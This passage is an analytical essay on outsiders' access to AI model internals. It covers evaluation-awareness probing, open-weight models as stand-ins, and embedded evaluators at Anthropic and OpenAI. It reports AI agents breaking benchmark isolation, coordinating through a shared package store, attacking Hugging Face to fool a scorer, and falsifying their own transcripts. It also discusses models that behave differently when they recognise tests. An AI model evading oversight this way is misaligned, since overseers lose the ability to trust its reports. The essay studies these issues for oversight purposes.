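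Anthropic has tested its autoencoders on one problem with a known answer. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI auditors then tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

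Apollo also claims that a signal in the activations is harder to suppress through training than one in the text. This is plausible, because developers train models on their outputs and not usually on what a probe reads. But the essay cites no experiment that compares the two, and the advantage could shrink if developers trained against internal signals.

If a model behaves worse after researchers use steering to inhibit its awareness of being tested, the cause may be the loss of that awareness or something else that the steering changed. Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview with directions for positive emotions increased its destructive actions, while directions for negative emotions reduced them, though these directions have no obvious connection to tests. A useful control would be to inhibit unrelated directions by the same amount and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.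 Steering can also be imprecise. When Fraser-Taliente's team edited an explanation to make Opus 4.6 end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

Evaluators can also try to keep models from recognising tests by making the tests more realistic. AISI built a tool for this on Petri, an open-source program for alignment tests. The tool imitates the environments in which companies deploy models. Outsiders can do similar work through an API, and this approach avoids the side effects of steering. But to check whether a model still suspected a test, they would need to see its full reasoning, and also its activations, because the model may not write down its suspicions.

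## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outsiders who cannot read a closed model's activations can read those of an open-weight model and assume that the closed one works in a similar way. Written out, this inference has three premises:

1. An open-weight model has a certain mechanism, M.
2. A closed model resembles it in architecture, training and behaviour.
3. Models that resemble each other in these ways usually share mechanisms like M.

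Researchers who find a property M in an open-weight model may conclude that a closed model probably has M too. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that Llama, Meta's open-weight model, has M, and thinks a closed model has a 60% chance of having M if Llama does. The researcher should then be 57% confident that both models have M. More experiments on Llama could raise this to 60% at most, because they don't test the closed model.

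### Probing Llama 3.3 70B for evaluation awareness

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether Llama 3.3 70B distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The study looked for the distinction in the model's activations because asking the model directly would have suggested that it was in a test.

The researchers built their main probe by giving the model questions about whether it was being evaluated, with "yes" or "no" already filled in as the answer. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gave a direction in each of the model's 80 layers. They could then score any other prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

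The best of these probes, from layer 23, had an AUC of 0.816 on a labelled set of test prompts and real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A random direction scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. A probe trained only on the difference between answering yes and no scored 0.682, so some of the signal may not be specific to tests. The team also chose the layer using the same prompts it used to calculate the reported score, which probably inflated the score slightly.

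The team then ran the probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37% of one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the other three. The prompts in the first set were shorter and closer to real situations, which may explain the lower figure. The probe also misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests because they looked like benchmark problems.

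These results are good evidence that Llama's activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but they don't show that Llama uses this information. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that evaluation awareness may be weaker in Llama than in frontier models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and that their method may not generalise to more advanced models.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

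A few months later, Anthropic examined the same question in a closed model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on probing and inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more.

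In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, also seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had found only modest effects on behaviour.

The general finding from Llama therefore held for at least two closed models. But Claude models' answers already included suspicions of being tested, so researchers had good reason to expect an internal sign of this. The confirmation would be more impressive if the Llama study had predicted something less obvious, such as which prompts Claude would treat as tests. Anthropic's work also showed that the representations influenced behaviour, which outsiders could not have learned from Llama's probe scores.

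### Mechanisms that recur across models

Researchers have to decide what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing what the components do, where they are, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, and what geometric structure they have.

Trott tested two of these comparisons on attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between tokens. Trott searched Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for the heads that attend mostly to the token immediately before the current one. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

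These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head in each model attended to the previous token. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the models' predictions.

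Induction heads provide broader evidence. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Trott cites studies that found them at similar relative depths in models of various sizes. Any model that predicts text benefits from noticing repetition, so it is reasonable to expect closed models to have them too. Trott suspects that mechanisms tied this closely to the training task generalise better than ones that researchers define in terms of abstract human concepts. Evaluation awareness is one of these abstract concepts.

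Comparing models with different designs is harder. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no real counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. *Towards Universality* (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders to compare features instead of neurons.

A newer tool separates the features that two models share from those that only one has. xskill's *A “diff” tool for AI* summarises work by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, who found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model of the same size built on Qwen. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B and one for refusing requests on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening or suppressing these features changed the models' behaviour accordingly. Such features probably reflect what each developer trained its model to do, so a researcher who studied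 only Llama would have no reason to expect the copyright feature in an OpenAI model.

### Findings that did not carry over

If evaluation awareness grew steadily with size, outsiders could measure it in small open models and forecast it in large closed ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reported that the performance of probes for evaluation awareness rose with model size according to a power law. The researchers used Nguyen's probing method on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They left out Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected that the training data had included benchmark questions. They could not check the forecast on closed models.

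Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Google's Gemma 2. Manek also asked each model directly whether 400 prompts came from tests or real use. A selection of the results shows how much models in one family can differ:

| Model | AUC of best probe | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
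|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 97.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30.4% | 50.7% |

Someone who studied Gemma 2 2B and assumed Gemma 2 27B worked the same way would have been wrong about how strong the signal was, where to find it, and whether the model could report it. These two models come from the same developer and family, so they should be much more alike than Llama and Claude.

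Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test questions. The models could not complete partial questions accurately, and they assigned the questions slightly lower probability than similar ones, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain why Qwen departs from the trend. Chaudhary's team measured Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so both sets of measurements could be right. But a forecast that works for only some open families is a poor basis for claims about a closed one. A weak probe score could also mean that the method works poorly on Gemma 2 27B, rather than that the model lacks the information.

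Findings from closed models can also fail to transfer to open-weight ones. An Anthropic study found that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had added to their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to reproduce this on the closest open-weight match its author could find for a large Claude model. The experiment added two of the original concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, and Llama did not show the effect.

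The ability to introspect may be specific to Anthropic's training or to its strongest models. But the test was small, covering two concepts and one layer, and the author had to run Llama with 8-bit weights to afford the hardware. If the result is correct, outsiders with only Llama would have found no introspection and might have wrongly concluded that Claude had none either.

### Undisclosed training

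The second premise, that the two models resemble each other, is hard to judge because developers of closed models disclose little about how they made them. Most developers of open-weight models also withhold some of this information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change a model substantially. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to post-training. Post-training can also change the mechanisms that safety researchers want to study. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during post-training. Two models with the same architecture and similar base training could therefore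 differ in their awareness of evaluations.

An open-weight model from the same developer might be a closer match. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 3, but classes them as non-frontier. It lists no open-weight model from Anthropic. A model from the same developer may be trained more like the closed one but differ more from it in ability. On an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150.0. That 9.2-point gap is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

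### How far open models trail in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models with a score of 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares this with 337 for the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. By then, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

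Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the skill tested and the models chosen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual test on furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking. AISI has also compared models' hacking skills, and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, has compared their overall abilities. Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete.

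| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Several | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
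| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General test suite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The best open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by three to four months in general and by about half a year in some specialised skills. These figures leave out models companies have not released, so the gap to the strongest models in existence is larger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

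A lag of a few months can be long enough to miss an important change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but it performed like a Claude model from February on short hacking tasks and like one from the previous November on long ones. Researchers studying its internals in June would have been studying hacking skills from before the jump. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the newest closed models. Researchers cannot learn how a closed model does something by studying the weights of an open model that cannot do it.

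Interpretability research also takes time, and costs push researchers towards smaller models. Nguyen's paper appeared about seven months after Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, and the 2026 introspection experiment used a model from 2024. A new finding may therefore describe abilities a year or more behind the frontier, even though a better open-weight model is available.

Open models are better stand-ins for closed ones for some safety findings than for others. If an open model can carry out a cyberattack, the best closed models probably can too, but an open model's failure is little evidence that a stronger model would also fail. A model's tendencies, such as whether it behaves differently in tests, don't necessarily increase or decrease steadily with its abilities, so an outsider cannot assume that a closed model is better or worse in this respect.

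### The comparison with animal models

Medical researchers often study animals when they cannot experiment on people. In 1921, Frederick Banting and Charles Best lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs with an extract from the pancreas, and doctors began treating patients with insulin the next year. Dogs and people regulate blood sugar in similar ways because they inherited the system from a common ancestor. Other animal results transfer badly to people. For example, mice and rats can tolerate doses of thalidomide that cause severe birth defects in people.

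As in biology, a stand-in can be good for one question and bad for another. Biologists expect basic functions that many species share to transfer better than traits that differ between related species. Interpretability researchers can similarly trust results about induction heads more than results about behaviour that depends on a developer's post-training. Trott also draws on neuroscience, where researchers match cell types across brains by their genes, function, timing and connections.

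Outsiders who study an open-weight model in place of a closed one cannot examine the closed model's weights or training to find out how closely related the two are, as biologists can by comparing the genomes of mice and people. A drug that works in mice also has to pass trials in people before doctors can prescribe it. The equivalent of a human trial for a claim about a closed model's mechanism is an experiment on its internals, which only the developer or someone with its permission can run.

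Stand-in research on AI has one practical advantage over animal research: researchers can run the same experiment on dozens of open-weight models at little cost. However, even if a property appeared in all of 15 independent, randomly chosen models, up to 18% of models could still lack it, at 95% confidence. Open-weight models are neither independent nor randomly chosen, and the closed model may be stronger than all of them.

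### Choosing between the two strategies

An outsider with a limited budget may have to choose between studying the behaviour of the right model and studying the internals of a similar one. The better choice depends on the question:

| Question | Better strategy |
|---|---|
| Can this product produce a harmful answer? | Behaviour of the closed model |
| How often does it do so in a given setting? | Behaviour of the closed model, if its version stays fixed |
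| Can a language model recognise a test without mentioning it? | Internals of an open-weight model |
| Can a new detection tool find a hidden behaviour? | Internals of an open-weight model with that behaviour deliberately trained into it |
| How does a mechanism arise during training? | Internals of a model with public data and training snapshots |
| Does unspoken test recognition change this closed model's behaviour? | Neither alone |

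The first two questions are about a specific product, and even a perfect explanation of Llama would not answer them. The next two are about what is possible, so one well-studied model can be enough. For research on training, Michaelov and colleagues recommend models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also publish data and snapshots. They add that comparing several training runs with different random starting points gives stronger evidence. These models are weaker than the best open-weight ones, so the researcher again gives up similarity to the frontier in return for access.

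An outsider can make progress on the last question by combining the strategies. One design uses the open model's internals to predict the closed model's behaviour. The researcher trains or borrows a probe on Llama that scores how much a prompt resembles a test, and writes pairs of prompts that make the same request but get very different scores. The researcher then sends both prompts to Claude and measures whether it misbehaves less often on the higher-scoring one. The experiment also needs control pairs that differ just as much in wording but have similar scores. If Claude's behaviour differed only within the first set of pairs, this would be evidence that Claude responds to something like the property that the probe detects in Llama. It would not prove that Claude computes it in the same way, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

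A related experiment would delete one phrase at a time from a prompt and record how each deletion changes the open and closed models' answers. If the same phrases affect both models' answers, the open model is a more credible stand-in than if the two models only agree on the final answer.

Researchers can also test the inference by treating one open-weight model as if it were closed. They would study the other models, write down what they expect to find in the one set aside, and only then examine it. Chaudhary's trend would have failed this test on Qwen. Repeating the test for many mechanisms would show which kinds tend to transfer, and whether similarity in size, developer or behaviour best predicts transfer. This would give a measured estimate to replace the 60% in the example at the start of this section, although it could be too high for a closed model stronger than any in the experiment.

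Open-weight models are also useful for developing tools such as probes. Hua has worked on training models to act differently during evaluations, which gives researchers a known behaviour to look for. They can measure how often a probe misses that behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, then ask a developer to run the same probe on a closed model, perhaps inside a secure enclave. The claim about the closed model would then rest on that model's activations, and the open-weight models would be needed only to check that the probe works. The probe would still need some testing on the closed model, because Manek's results suggest that a probe that works at one layer of one model can fail at the same layer of another.

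## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A researcher who has checked a detection tool on open-weight models needs a developer's help to run it on a closed model. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and brought a few outside evaluators into their companies. These embedded evaluators have some of the access that employees have.

Outside evaluators working inside a company can be given access to a model's internals, such as its activations, and to the company's records, such as logs of what models have done. They also need permission to publish before anyone else can judge their evidence. A company can grant any one of these and refuse the rest.

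### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness turned out to be unusable. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

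METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two originally planned. OpenAI invited them back once to run more experiments and ask how it had assembled the data, and again to study a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

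The investigators worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The chains of thought showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, which a log of actions alone could not have established.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence, partly because the agents had tampered with them. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to change what it would find. Some made a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found small falsifications like this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Premise 1 of the observability argument is that researchers can record everything in an artificial network exactly. But a program has to make the recording, and an agent that can run code may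 be able to interfere with it. According to its *Updates* page, METR argued in October that companies should therefore treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure.

Some messages and activity were missing from the data, and the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

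Researchers also can't experiment on a transcript. To find out whether an agent attacked because its task was impossible, for example, they would want to rerun it with a possible task and compare the results. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. API customers therefore could not try to reproduce the behaviour on the same model.

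OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

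METR also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and said this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions. Any evaluator that depends on a company's invitation faces the same pressure, however much data the company shares.

### The promises of September

METR had worked with companies' private information before. Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees for METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. In 2026, METR published accounts of two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's internal systems for monitoring agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

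The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for a more regular presence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might also corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the developer's conduct, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. An evaluator needs logs, documents and conversations with staff to investigate these risks. Apollo's remaining concern is that models recognise tests, and activations matter more for investigating that.

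Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. They would examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. This would include checking whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of its safeguards. The principles also gave developers time to fix problems before publication and allowed them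 to request redactions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already begun a longer project at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. It again took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

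The post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what Anthropic shared with it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic provided measures of its training methods, the computing power it devoted to each area, internal models' benchmark scores, its own analyses of the research speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. These are company records, not weights or activations, and they are much more useful than activations would be for assessing the pace of a company's research.

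METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9.

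With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

Readers can examine the reasoning behind the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a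 table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The redactions make it hard to judge whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, so readers lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

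METR's access was still useful to the public, because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

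METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version gave readers little reason to suspect how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and it let METR publish this disagreement.

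### Four groups at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. The company said that assessors would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment required. Mowshowitz quotes its descriptions of the work, and Transluce published its own terms:

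| Group | What it will study | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training snapshots, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots of the model from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
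| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, using Goodfire's own interpretability platform |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions.

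METR's assessment concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI limits METR to a single training run, but within that run METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tools missed. This gives it more freedom than an evaluator who only reruns the company's tests. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

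Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI and can run some of their own tools and tests on the available models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and how any refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

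Of the four descriptions, only Goodfire's makes analyzing a model's internals the main task. Goodfire's team will therefore have something close to what Olah had with InceptionV1, but with a frontier developer's own models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

### Who pays

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI is also supplying the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. METR's standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments but accept free API credits. It can afford this because funders committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August.

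Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Readers would have more reason to trust an unfavourable finding from Transluce or METR than one from Goodfire, because their main purpose is to inform people outside the company as well as inside it. Still, an interpretability team can do excellent work for a client, and refusing the offer may be a sign of independence.

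Even an unpaid evaluator can want to stay on good terms with a company. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI could decline to offer it after a damaging report. Transluce plans to disclose refusals, which would make refusing more embarrassing for OpenAI but would not prevent it.

### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

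Information from conversations has an extra restriction, which is that Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it, or if Apollo can establish the point independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and report what it found. If the logs didn't settle the matter, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

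A reasonable argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. But the rule also gives the company a veto over information that exists only in people's memories. Records can reduce the need for attestation, so the rule makes access to logs more important.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limitation because the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was one of them.

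Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee if it cannot resolve them with its contact at the company or with executives. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, could act on evidence that the public never sees, but outsiders could not check whether it had acted well.

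### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the programme far more limited than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo's announcement also refers to "scoped rules of access".

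Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

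These restrictions matter because evaluators can only request a document or test that they know or suspect exists. Von Arx argued that employees help outside evaluators notice what they have overlooked. Slack messages could do the same by showing what staff worried about before anyone prepared an answer for an evaluator. Employees may also be less willing to raise doubts about a safety test if the company has to know about the conversation.

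OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

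Companies also have good reasons to be careful with secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A small nonprofit that holds several AI companies' secrets would still be an attractive target, and a company's Slack contains much that is unrelated to safety. These concerns are a better reason to have assessors read messages on the company's own computers than to withhold all messages from them.

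Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz finds this account plausible but fears that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. The fuller Transluce assessment planned for 2027 will be one test of whether the pilots lead to broader access.

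Apollo is free to describe these limits, which is a strength of the programme. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement on this an essential part of the pilot, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Readers will then be able to tell whether Apollo found no subversion in the logs or couldn't get the logs.

### Researchers who are not embedded

These arrangements mainly improve access to companies' records. METR saw information about Anthropic's research that no API customer could have inferred from a model's answers, and Apollo should learn details of OpenAI's training that would otherwise stay inside the company. For a few evaluators, this access greatly weakens the objection to premise 2, the claim that researchers can get the numbers they want. But that premise is about a network's weights and activations, and only Goodfire's agreement is mainly about those.

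The thousands of researchers who use closed models in their papers still have the same API access. They cannot check an embedded team's work by analysing the same data unless the company lets the team publish it.

Outsiders gain better information about which of a company's claims to trust, as with METR's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. Transluce's review could help them decide how much weight to give the alignment results in OpenAI's system cards, even if they never see the tests. Published scores for internal models can also correct a misleading public picture. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could attribute Anthropic's recent progress to a single jump with Mythos, but that the internal models' scores make a general acceleration hard to deny.

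An embedded evaluator with access to activations could also take a probe that an academic had developed on open-weight models, run it on the company's models, and report the score even if it contradicted the academic's prediction. Transluce's permission to use its own tools at OpenAI is a small step in this direction, though its stated access covers outputs and reasoning rather than activations. A company would still have to approve such an experiment and the release of its result.

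Some critics want to give the redacted evidence to public authorities instead. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to read METR's full report. If Congress kept the evidence confidential, people with no stake in METR's relationship with the company could examine it without handing it to competitors. Academic researchers would still not see it. Transluce cautions that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and it plans to keep supporting efforts to give other researchers more access.

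## How much of a brain can now be recorded and mapped

Premise 4 of the observability argument is that nobody can observe a brain nearly as well as they can observe an artificial network. Neuroscientists can now observe much more of a brain than they could when Olah compared the two fields in 2021. They have mapped the whole brains of three adult fruit flies, and they can film most of the neurons in a young fish's brain while the fish reacts to what it sees.

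These results come from two kinds of measurement. Recording shows what living neurons do from moment to moment, so it corresponds to saving an artificial neural network's activations. Mapping shows which neurons connect to which, but researchers have to kill the animal first. The resulting map, called a connectome, corresponds to a list of the artificial network's connections that lacks most of the information about their weights.

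### Recording living neurons

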